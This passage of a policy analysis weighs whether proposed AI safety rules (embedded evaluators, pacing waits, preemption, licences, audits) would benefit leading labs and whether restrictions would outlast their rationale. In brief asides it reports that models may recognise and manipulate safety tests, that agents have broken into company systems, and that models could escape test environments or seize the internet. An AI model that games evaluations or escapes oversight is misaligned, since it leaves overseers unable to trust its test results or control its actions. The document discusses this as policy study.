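In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to supply some of its embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate frontier AI. The American Conservative incorrectly reported that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over that period.

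Anthropic's part is at least $200 million a year, or about 0.6 per cent of its revenue. The same amount would take 40 per cent of the revenue of a developer with $500 million a year. By the profit formula, a law requiring this spending would leave Anthropic better off if the law raised AI prices by more than 0.6 per cent, while the smaller developer would need a rise of more than 40 per cent.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, because a smaller developer would have fewer models and staff to watch. If it needed only a tenth as much evaluation, it would pay $20 million, or 4 per cent of its revenue, which is still more than six times Anthropic's share. Nobody yet knows the minimum amount of evaluation a developer would need, because there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or report.

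Small developers might struggle to pay for evaluation, but losing them would barely change the price of AI services. Ten developers with annual sales of $500 million each would sell $5 billion in total, less than a sixth of what Anthropic sells. OpenAI and Google could afford evaluators as easily as Anthropic can, and they would take on the small firms' customers. If Anthropic gains from the cost of evaluation, it will mostly be because the cost deters future competitors from starting.

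How developers split the bill matters more than its size. Anthropic is funding Accenture's work itself for now, but in the long term it wants the money to come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. If every developer paid the same amount into a pool, small firms would suffer most, as they did from the safety equipment in the twelve-firm example. If each paid 0.6 per cent of its revenue instead, Anthropic would still pay about $200 million while a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $3 million, and Anthropic would have almost no advantage left.

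### Exempting small developers

A revenue threshold has a similar effect. If a law on embedded evaluators used SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, companies below it would pay nothing, so the law wouldn't drive any of them out of the market or give customers a reason to pay more. Anthropic would then be about $200 million a year worse off.

A company growing past $500 million would face a sudden cost. If evaluation cost $20 million and the company kept half of each extra dollar of sales, it would need another $40 million in sales to cover that. That might make a company pause at the threshold, but it wouldn't stop one that expected to grow much larger.

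Thresholds based only on the model give small firms less protection. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold set at today's frontier will later cover many ordinary models, including those of firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate the company instead of the model. Anthropic's June framework combines a computing threshold with financial ones, so it would cover a start-up with no sales only if the start-up spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. For such a company, a $20 million evaluation bill would be less than 2 per cent of its research budget.

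### Waiting before AI improves AI

Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. This wait might affect competition more than evaluators would. Its value to a lab depends on who else has to wait and how far behind they are.

Mozilla estimated in September that leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The American labs were much closer to each other. In mid-November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on one index that combines many tests and trailed it by three points on another, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

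Suppose a lab makes no progress at all while it waits. It then loses two to three months each time, with these results after one wait:

| Who waits | Lab's lead over open-weight developers | Lab's position against another leading American lab |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 months | Level |
| Every developer in the world | 4 months | Level |
| American developers only | 1 to 2 months | Level |
| This lab only | 1 to 2 months | 2 to 3 months behind |

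Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The table supports this claim only if every developer waits. Many of the open-weight developers are in China, where an American law wouldn't reach them. A lab that cared only about profit would therefore want an agreement with China, or restrictions on Chinese models, to accompany the wait.

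The losses in the table are upper limits, because staff could continue their research during a wait, with help from older models. The lab would lose only the newest model's help. If that model made research 10 per cent faster than the previous one did, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set the lab back by between five and eight days. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If the lab lost all of that help, research would run at about half speed, and the same wait would set it back by 30 to 45 days.

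A lab would lose little from the wait in the years when the rule mattered least. It would lose much more if each new model doubled the speed of research, which is also when the people who fear runaway self-improvement would most want the wait.

Even a worldwide rule could shrink a leader's advantage, depending on which models it covered. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for any of its new models that advances the frontier. If a law used the same test, a developer four months behind could catch up without ever waiting, because its models would only reach a level that someone else had already passed. The claim that the leader keeps its lead when everyone waits therefore depends on how the rule defines the models it covers, and nobody has drafted that definition yet.

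### Preemption and the power to block a model

Preemption would save the labs money without raising their competitors' costs. A lab that has to file similar reports in California, New York and Illinois would rather file one with the federal government, but so would every other developer those states regulate. Small companies would gain less because the state laws already exempt most of them.

Paperwork is probably the smallest cost of the rules. Anthropic takes in about $2.7 billion a month. If a new model would account for a tenth of that and a state blocked its release for a month, Anthropic would lose about $270 million in sales, more than it spends on evaluators in a year under the Accenture deal. It would recover some of those sales later and save the cost of running the model, but the possible loss helps explain why Anthropic's leaked draft bill was so careful about who could block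 a model and on what evidence.

This kind of protection isn't a rent, because the money doesn't come from limits on competition. If it left the public worse protected, it would be closer to corrosive capture than to bootlegging. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Amodei's later principles would leave states free to go further, and a law that followed them would give the labs much less of this protection.

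### Protection from lawsuits

Ball's paper proposed a voluntary scheme much like the early version of California's SB 813. A developer certified by a private body would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

Voluntary certification that protects developers from lawsuits over misuse could favour large companies. Suppose certification costs $20 million a year whatever a company's size, and developers expect these lawsuits to cost them 1 per cent of revenue. Anthropic would pay $20 million to avoid losses of $326 million. A company with $500 million in revenue would expect to lose only $5 million, so it wouldn't buy certification. Only companies with revenue above $2 billion would. The large firms would then have a cost advantage of nearly 1 per cent of revenue, at the expense of people who could no longer sue.

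Cheaper certification would let more companies in, and Ball wants the certifying bodies to compete partly on cost. They could also compete by being lenient, a risk he acknowledges and includes safeguards against. Amodei said in November that complying with federal law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits, so Anthropic isn't currently asking for such a shield.

### Permission to coordinate

An exemption from antitrust law could let the labs share research on making models safe, but it could also let them agree on how fast to improve them.

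Ball argues for sharing safety research among developers, since duplicating it uses up scarce computing power. Developers risk breaking antitrust law if they pass results to each other directly, so he suggests that the government or a private body act as a go-between. An antitrust exemption limited to sharing safety research would save the labs some money and do little to restrict competition.

An agreement on pace could be worth far more. Suppose each lab spends $4 billion developing a generation of models and releases one every six months, for a total of $8 billion a year. If all the labs agreed to take eight months instead, each would release one and a half generations a year and spend $6 billion, saving ten times what Anthropic expects to spend on evaluators each year. These figures are invented, but the example shows why critics worry more about coordination than about audits.

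The yearly saving of $2 billion is about 6 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and a slowdown could easily cost the company more than that if customers left for open-weight developers that kept going. Investors could lose too. Before the listing, some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or 46 times its yearly revenue, which makes sense only if they expect enormous growth. An investor who wants a 10 per cent return would pay about $20 billion for an extra $2 billion a year, so shareholders would be worse off if slower progress cut the company's value by even 1.4 per cent.

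The American Conservative argues that the labs want a cartel because they aren't profitable. That fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had two consecutive profitable quarters, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf's own objection is that Anthropic shouldn't decide the speed of the race because it is winning. A leader does have the most to gain from a rule that keeps everyone in place, although by November Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was small or non-existent.

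The American Conservative also compares embedded evaluators with the published rates that American railways once lobbied for. Once rates were public, a railway that had agreed to keep its prices up could no longer offer secret discounts. Evaluators could reveal whether a lab was breaking an agreement to slow down. But a genuine safety agreement would need the same check, so wanting evaluators isn't a sign of a cartel. The content of the evaluators' reports would be better evidence, because competitors need to know whether a lab has used a model before its waiting period ended, but they don't need its prices or launch dates.

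If Congress set the pace by law, as Amodei has said he would prefer, labs wouldn't need permission to coordinate. If the labs were offered a law and still insisted on a private agreement, the charge that they are forming a cartel would become much more persuasive.

The leading labs would have less to gain from a ban on superintelligence because, like Yandle's bootleggers, they still need customers. Karpf writes that Anthropic has been boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A permanent ban would probably put much of that market out of reach. Amodei opposes a halt, though Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

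### Standards and open-weight models

The most valuable rule for the labs might be a technical standard that open-weight developers can't meet. Such a standard could grow out of the tasks that Ball's paper says frontier developers should take on, which include monitoring how people use their models and detecting illegal requests. A company can do this when it runs its models on its own computers, but usually can't if it publishes a model's parameters. It also can't guarantee its other safeguards then, because anyone with the parameters can remove them.

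If a standard requiring such monitoring removed open-weight models from the American market and let the labs charge 5 per cent more, Anthropic would take in an extra $1.6 billion a year, provided it kept its sales. After paying for its evaluators, it would be about $1.4 billion ahead. The 5 per cent is a guess, but open-weight models are the labs' cheapest competition, so removing them from the market would probably raise prices much more than the loss of a few small closed developers would.

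Tom's Hardware cites a July Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of later calls to pace AI development "very suspicious", since cheap Chinese models were then undercutting American ones. She also believes the companies are genuinely worried about safety.

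People already distribute versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse harmful requests, and Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, thinks the harm from these versions outweighs their value to researchers. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of open-weight models at the frontier probably still outweighed the added risk, but said this could change. A fair test of the labs' motives would be how they responded to a standard that let developers publish any model shown to lack dangerous abilities. If the labs fought it without offering a safety reason, their opposition would resemble the eastern coal producers' opposition to the lower sulphur limit.

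If an industry body wrote the standards, the labs would have more chances to choose requirements they already meet. Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, so that no single group of firms controls the rules. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. Microsoft has its own interest in preventing a few labs from setting the rules.

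Research on capture in AI policy gives some support to these worries. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, most of whom thought that companies influenced it by setting the agenda. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce weak rules, no rules or rules with the wrong priorities, rather than rules strict enough to shut out competitors. Interviews can show what experts suspect, but they can't establish whether it has happened. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), reports Yew and Judge's argument that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

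Tran and colleagues looked for one form of capture, in which a company could overwhelm regulators with technical material that only it has the staff to produce. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and counted the evidence each comment cited. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. So they found little support for the idea that firms capture policy through public comments alone. But labs can also inform officials through private meetings, draft bills and demonstrations of unreleased models, which wouldn't appear in the comments.

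### What Anthropic has given up

Anthropic has also accepted restrictions that its competitors didn't share. It delayed training its next model and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. It moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' abilities to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Earlier in the year, it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

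If that is right, Anthropic gave up more by holding back Mythos than by any of the other choices. The 14-day wait would delay research by only two weeks if all work stopped, and by little more than a day if the newest model speeds up research by 10 per cent. Anthropic wants a law that makes everyone wait four to six times as long. A company that was worried about safety but couldn't risk falling behind would make that choice, and so would one that was thinking only of its competitors.

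Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can check the new one. Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading. But the newsletter concedes that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

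Anthropic may get back some of what it gave up. During the delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which should make its models harder to steal. A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. thezvi quotes Amodei as saying he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices had won them over, so that those companies would copy the practices.

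Share prices don't show whether the restrictions help or hurt the labs. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, but funds tracking a large share index also had to buy the stock by the end of that day. The rise may therefore have had nothing to do with the essay, though Maloney and McCormick might have taken it as a sign that investors expected to profit.

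Nathan Calvin of Encode has questioned whether Anthropic's conduct as a whole matches its warnings. He pointed to its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its decision to drop an earlier promise to slow down on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including the Mythos delay and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He admitted that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic little choice.

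These sacrifices count against the simplest version of the bootlegger charge, in which a lab wants restrictions only for its competitors, but a lab could still be restraining itself partly to make a general rule more likely.

### Links between labs and evaluators

Accenture may have a clearer commercial interest in compulsory evaluation than any lab does, because it would be selling the service. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it work for other developers too, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. A law requiring embedded evaluators would bring it customers, much as the ethanol mandate brought customers to ethanol producers.

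Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies set up a business group to help other firms use Claude, and Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. An evaluation that damaged Claude's reputation could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that independent evaluators should not belong to frontier companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture appears not to meet the second condition.

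David Sacks and others make a different complaint about METR, which agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. They say it is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative reports that some of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it was expected to use its own money for the work at Anthropic.

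Both accounts can be true, since a foundation is neither an AI company nor an executive. METR's reply addresses direct payment, the most obvious way to influence an evaluator, but not the possibility that people who share friends, donors and opinions will judge each other kindly. But personal links are weak evidence of bias in such a small field. In his paper, Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, thanks Calvin, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, three people who have been on different sides of the fight over AI rules.

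METR's findings are better evidence of its independence than its acquaintances are, and so far they are mixed. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Its finding that AI was nearly doubling the pace of Anthropic's progress supports Amodei's case for slowing down, but also makes Anthropic's models look impressive. A harder test will come when an evaluator's objection would delay a profitable model. If Anthropic still chooses and pays its evaluators then, one that objects will risk losing its contract.

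## Whether AI restrictions would survive a weaker case for them

The ethanol mandate and the cyclamate ban both outlasted much of the evidence behind them. No AI restriction has been in the same position, because nobody has yet shown that frontier AI is less dangerous than it looked. Any forecast therefore has to rely on what each party would gain or lose from repeal, and on a few AI restrictions that ended for other reasons.

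### What would count as a weaker case

The case for restricting AI could weaken if researchers found reliable ways to control it, if the harms that advocates predicted did not appear, or if other safeguards provided enough protection. For example, hospitals and power companies might use AI to fix their security flaws before attackers could exploit them.

People would argue over whether any of these had happened. In February Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests for biological weapons risk. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a large laboratory trial, which was also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. A study that found this year's models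 safe might likewise not appear until next year, when advocates could reasonably object that it proved nothing about the new ones.

Another weakness of tests of control is that a dangerous model could behave well because it had recognised the test. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for its own models, that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Researchers would then need other evidence, such as a way to read a model's aims from its inner workings, and they would have to agree that the method worked.

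Predictions of harm are easier to check when they come with dates. In September 2026 Amodei said he feared that AI agents working together might seize "the entire internet" in six months to a year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If nothing like this has happened by September 2027, critics will say he was wrong. He could answer that he said only that it could happen, and that the labs' pauses made it less likely.

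No incident that the leading labs had disclosed by early November had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts. Some people will conclude from this record that catastrophe is unlikely, while others will conclude that AI agents which have already broken into other companies' systems need restricting before they do something worse.

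With evidence this unclear, the result would depend heavily on who had to prove what. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. If a law required this, unresolved doubts would keep a restriction in place, as they did with cyclamate. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would instead require the government to convince a federal judge before blocking a model, so the same doubts would favour release.

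### A quiet period under a rule

A few years without a disaster might show only that the rule was working, though they would be the most obvious argument for repealing it. Suppose that serious accidents would happen every two years without a rule, and that the rule prevents nine in ten of them. Accidents would then happen every 20 years on average, so five years without one would be normal, as they would be if the danger had disappeared. Without the rule, five years with no accidents would be much more informative, because two or three would be expected in that time if the danger were still real.

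Evidence from companies that a rule doesn't cover would help in judging the rule. The federal board didn't control fares on flights within California, so those fares showed what airlines would charge without its control. The nearest equivalent in AI might be the developers that a rule exempts, but they would mostly have weaker models, so their safety record would be little evidence of how safe the strongest models are.

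If labs had to report every near miss, such as a model getting out of a test environment, and the reports became rarer while models became more capable, that would be better evidence of reliable control than the absence of disasters. The evidence would still depend on the labs reporting honestly.

A period without catastrophe can also discredit a warning that was right. In a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause in AI development could backfire. If the pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when they needed one. Those who had warned of danger would also lose credibility if governments ignored calls for a pause and no catastrophe followed.

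### Two restrictions that ended quickly

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It removed that pledge on 24 February 2026.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

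Anthropic attributed the change to ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to provide. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

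Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because keeping it alone might hurt the company and achieve little. It didn't claim that the danger had shrunk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought the company had broken its commitments. Voluntary rules are also easy to keep changing, and Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May. But the company later held back models and delayed training without the pledge, so a company that drops a promise to pause may still do so.

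The federal restrictions of June 2026 lasted only 18 days. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared users could get around the models' safeguards. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone.

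Two weeks later the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

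The White House had also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and that restriction ended within weeks too. Ramzanali and Lenhart attribute the end of both restrictions to informal negotiations. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this approach "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. Anthropic's new safeguards may have justified lifting the controls, but the talks were private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the danger had shrunk or the government had simply got what it wanted.

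Neither episode is much of a guide to how long a statute would last. Anthropic's board can change the company's policy, and the Commerce Department can withdraw its order. Repealing a federal law requires the agreement of both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature, so a few determined defenders have several chances to block the repeal. Anthropic's competitors may have gained some customers while its models were offline, but a gain that could vanish any day is hardly worth lobbying for. A law requiring evaluation might be in force for years before anyone proposed to end it, and by then firms would have hired staff and made investments that depended on it.

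The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because an official who lifts an order can impose another a month later, while Congress might take years to replace a law it repealed by mistake.

### Who would defend a rule and who would attack it

AI-risk advocates would fight repeal as long as they believed in the danger. If they stopped believing in it, they'd have little reason to defend the rule, although groups that raise money to fight AI risk might be slow to admit it. Encouragingly, many environmental groups did turn against corn ethanol as the evidence changed. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow AI down, but says advocates should accept that new evidence could make the available ways of doing so a bad idea on balance, even while a significant risk remained. Carlsmith works at Anthropic and was giving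 his own views.

Other advocates would need more than technical evidence to stop supporting restrictions. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that humanity had established neither the safety nor the legitimacy needed to create superintelligence. Someone who agrees might want a ban to stay until the public had consented, even if researchers had solved every control problem. People who fear that a small group could use AI to seize power might worry more as control improved, because the AI would follow that group's orders more reliably.

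Public dislike of AI could supply new Baptists as old ones left. A national poll cited by Reason found AI less popular than Donald Trump, Kamala Harris or the immigration enforcement agency. People who want to protect jobs or who distrust AI companies could defend a rule that Congress had adopted to prevent catastrophes, much as ethanol's supporters could fall back on arguments about oil imports and rural towns.

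The leading labs would welcome the repeal of rules that cost them more than the protection from competition was worth, and resist the repeal of the rest. The best evidence so far is Anthropic's change of policy, which gave up a duty that bound only Anthropic while recommending that third parties govern every relevant frontier developer. A company might do this out of fear or self-interest, and it would be hard to tell which until the company thought the danger had passed. If fear was its only motive, it should then ask Congress to free its competitors as well. In Anthropic's favour, the policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, which a firm hoping to shut them out would have no reason to want.

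Smaller developers would gain most from the repeal of a rule that covered them, but most current proposals exempt them, so they have no need to seek repeal. An AI rule could then last as the cyclamate ban has, partly because no company wants to spend the money to overturn it. If the rule used a fixed computing threshold, more firms would gradually cross it and gain a reason to seek repeal.

Open-weight developers would have a stronger motive to fight for repeal, because a rule might demand safeguards that they can't guarantee. Meta could be their most powerful ally. As of June, it was the only major American developer that hadn't agreed to voluntary federal review of its models, according to a report that Reason quotes. But Meta also makes models that it doesn't publish, and if it stopped publishing any, it might come to support a rule that burdened developers who still published theirs.

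Firms that sell evaluations would lose customers if the law stopped requiring evaluations, so an evaluator that told Congress they had become pointless might lose its whole business. Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators paid by the labs would also have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, which could drive clients away. An evaluator's business would therefore benefit most from finding that a model was safe enough to release but should be checked again the next year.

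Anthropic recognises part of this problem. Under its policy, outside reviewers shouldn't be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Accenture, which has many other clients, would survive the end of compulsory evaluation. A firm that only did evaluations might not, so specialists would probably fight harder to keep the law. This is a guess based on their incentives and the behaviour of ethanol producers, because there is no federal mandate for them to defend yet.

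An agency could lose staff and money if Congress repealed the rule it enforced. Its officials would also have personal reasons for caution, because the public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster, but few people would notice if they delayed a useful one for a year. The June controls show that officials sometimes lift restrictions quickly. However, political appointees made that decision, in an administration that wanted to keep the AI boom going. Career staff in a permanent licensing office would have less reason to hurry.

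An agency with broad powers could also loosen a rule without waiting for Congress. Charlie Bullock, quoted by thezvi, considered the rulemaking powers in the FRONTIER Act very strong and those in Anthropic's draft almost non-existent. Strong powers would let officials relax requirements after good news about safety, but also add requirements after bad news or lobbying.

Business customers would benefit from repeal if it brought them better or cheaper models. But a rule that delays new models would anger far fewer customers than one that removed existing models, as the June controls did, because a company can't easily miss a model that nobody has released. The dieters and diabetics who rebelled over saccharin in 1977 already used it and knew what they were about to lose.

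Some customers might help preserve the rule's effects. Baker Botts advised companies that depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing, incident reporting and security with their suppliers, because these were likely to shape future contracts. If those contracts came to require independent evaluation, labs would have to keep paying for it after the law ended.

### Three rules compared

The easiest rule to repeal would be a costly duty that gave the labs no protection from their rivals. California's SB 53 comes close, because its main duties bind only the largest developers. Repeal would save those labs money without exposing them to new competitors, so they would have no commercial reason to defend the law. If the advocates lost interest too, only inertia and the labs' wish to look responsible would protect it. That might be enough for a cheap reporting duty. A long compulsory delay before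 each release would cost the labs far more, giving them a strong reason to attack it as soon as the evidence for it weakened enough.

A licence combined with preemption of state law and liability protection would be much harder to end. No current federal bill includes all three, but each has appeared in some proposal. Repeal would let competitors enter without a licence, let states write their own rules and let more injured people sue, so a lab could still have good commercial reasons to keep all three even if it thought the danger had vanished.

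The labs might also try to keep only the parts they liked. If Congress removed the safety conditions but kept the preemption and the liability protection, the public would lose the federal safeguards without regaining the state laws and lawsuits they had replaced. Advocates who foresaw this might defend a licence they considered badly designed, because losing its safety conditions while the labs kept their protections would be worse.

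Anthropic is asking for much less than this package, since Amodei's November principles would let states go further and would leave existing liability unchanged. Anthony Cimino, in a reply included in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, gave the Atomic Energy Act as an example of federal preemption. The example may worry people who fear permanent restrictions, because nuclear power is their favourite case of regulation that kept growing.

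An audit regime would create a new industry of evaluators with an interest in the rule, and they would fight to keep it. The labs might not fight hard to end it, because a cost like Anthropic's share of the Accenture deal is well under 1 per cent of the company's revenue. Advocates might support audits long after they had given up on stricter measures, since audits would at least produce information.

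| Rule | Who would defend it | Who would attack it | Likely result if the case weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly duty without protection from rivals | Advocates, while they still believed in the danger | The labs that pay for it | Repeal if the duty is expensive; survival through inertia if it is cheap |
| Licence with preemption and liability protection | Leading labs; perhaps the licensing agency | Open-weight developers, new competitors, states, injured people | A long fight, perhaps ending with the duties gone and the protections still there |
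| Compulsory audits by paid evaluators | Evaluators, some advocates, perhaps business customers | Developers for whom audits are a large expense | Quiet survival |

The licence would have the richest defenders but also many opponents. Audits seem the most likely to remain, with little opposition, after the reason for them is gone, because hardly anyone would be determined to remove them, even though their defenders would be weaker. Keeping them might also do the least damage, because an audit by itself doesn't keep any product off the market.

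### The argument that restrictions would become permanent

Jeffrey Heninger's 2023 essay for AI Impacts, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, argues that regulation could stop AI for decades while the rest of society carries on as usual. His main example is nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but they have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. In Heninger's account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomical, and almost none that started construction after 1978 had opened by 2023.

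Heninger lists other technologies that people have held back with ordinary laws and social pressure, including geoengineering, human cloning and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Most of the global halts he studied had lasted about 50 years. He expects that AI can be controlled in a similar way, because only a few companies can make some of the equipment it needs. But he thinks effective bans take a concerted effort, as the past ones did.

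His examples show that restrictions can last, but few show a restriction outlasting the reasons for it. Most people who opposed biological weapons 50 years ago would oppose them today on the same grounds. He was also looking for technologies that had been stopped, so his list can't show how often restrictions end. In 1974 scientists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, and in 1975 they agreed to resume most of them under safety rules. The US government paused funding for certain risky virus research in 2014 and ended the pause in 2017. In Germany, by contrast, a three-month nuclear moratorium after the Fukushima accident in 2011 led to a law closing all the country's plants, and the last ones shut in 2023.

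Bostrom's paper suggests one reason for the difference. He thinks a government moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical, technical reasons than if a mass movement has made the technology itself shameful. The DNA scientists wanted to get back to work and mainly needed to agree on precautions. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement long before Fukushima. An AI rule that grew out of the labs' own testing would be more like the DNA case, and a ban on superintelligence that voters won by campaigning would be more like the German one.

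Bostrom fears that a short pause could become a "de facto permaban". One possible cause is hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the future steeply over the first short delay and much less over later ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee divides the value of anything t years away by 1 + t. Launching a powerful AI system does 10 units of harm on the day and brings 30 units of benefit five years later. Ten years before the launch, the harm counts as 10 ÷ 11, or 0.9, and the benefit as 30 ÷ 16, or 1.9, so the committee sets a launch date. When the date arrives, the harm counts as 10 and the benefit as 30 ÷ 6, or 5, so the committee postpones the launch for another ten years. When the new date arrives, it postpones again for the same reason.

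Delay could continue indefinitely even if everyone's preferences were consistent. Bostrom points out that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and by the time they are old, others with the same preference will have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing. A lab that slows down alone is unlikely to cause a permanent halt, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up.

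A long restriction could also create new reasons to keep it. If a law banned large training runs while chips and training methods kept improving, developers could use several years of improvements at once when the ban ended. Bostrom and Ord both mention this danger. Officials might then hesitate to lift the ban for fear of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, even if the original danger had shrunk.

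None of this requires a bootlegger. Coal and gas companies presumably sold more fuel because the United States built fewer nuclear plants, but Heninger doesn't discuss them, and the rules may have grown without their help. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* makes a similar point about the National Environmental Policy Act, under which federal agencies must study the environmental effects of their projects. Reformers have managed only small changes in the half century since it became law. If such rules last without a coalition, an AI rule that also made money for somebody could be even harder to remove.

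Some critics reject Bostrom's whole approach. His paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs timing mainly by the interests of people alive today, who might live longer if superintelligence arrived soon. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Another critic, in the online discussion of the paper, says the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. These objections to hurrying don't show that a pause would end on time.

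Heninger and Ord reply more directly that a very long halt might be acceptable. Heninger expects life without advanced AI to keep improving slowly. Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because it wouldn't end automatically, and society would have to decide there was a compelling case for lifting it. He thinks a long moratorium might become easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors lost interest, and Bostrom worries about much the same process.

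### The danger of ending a rule too early

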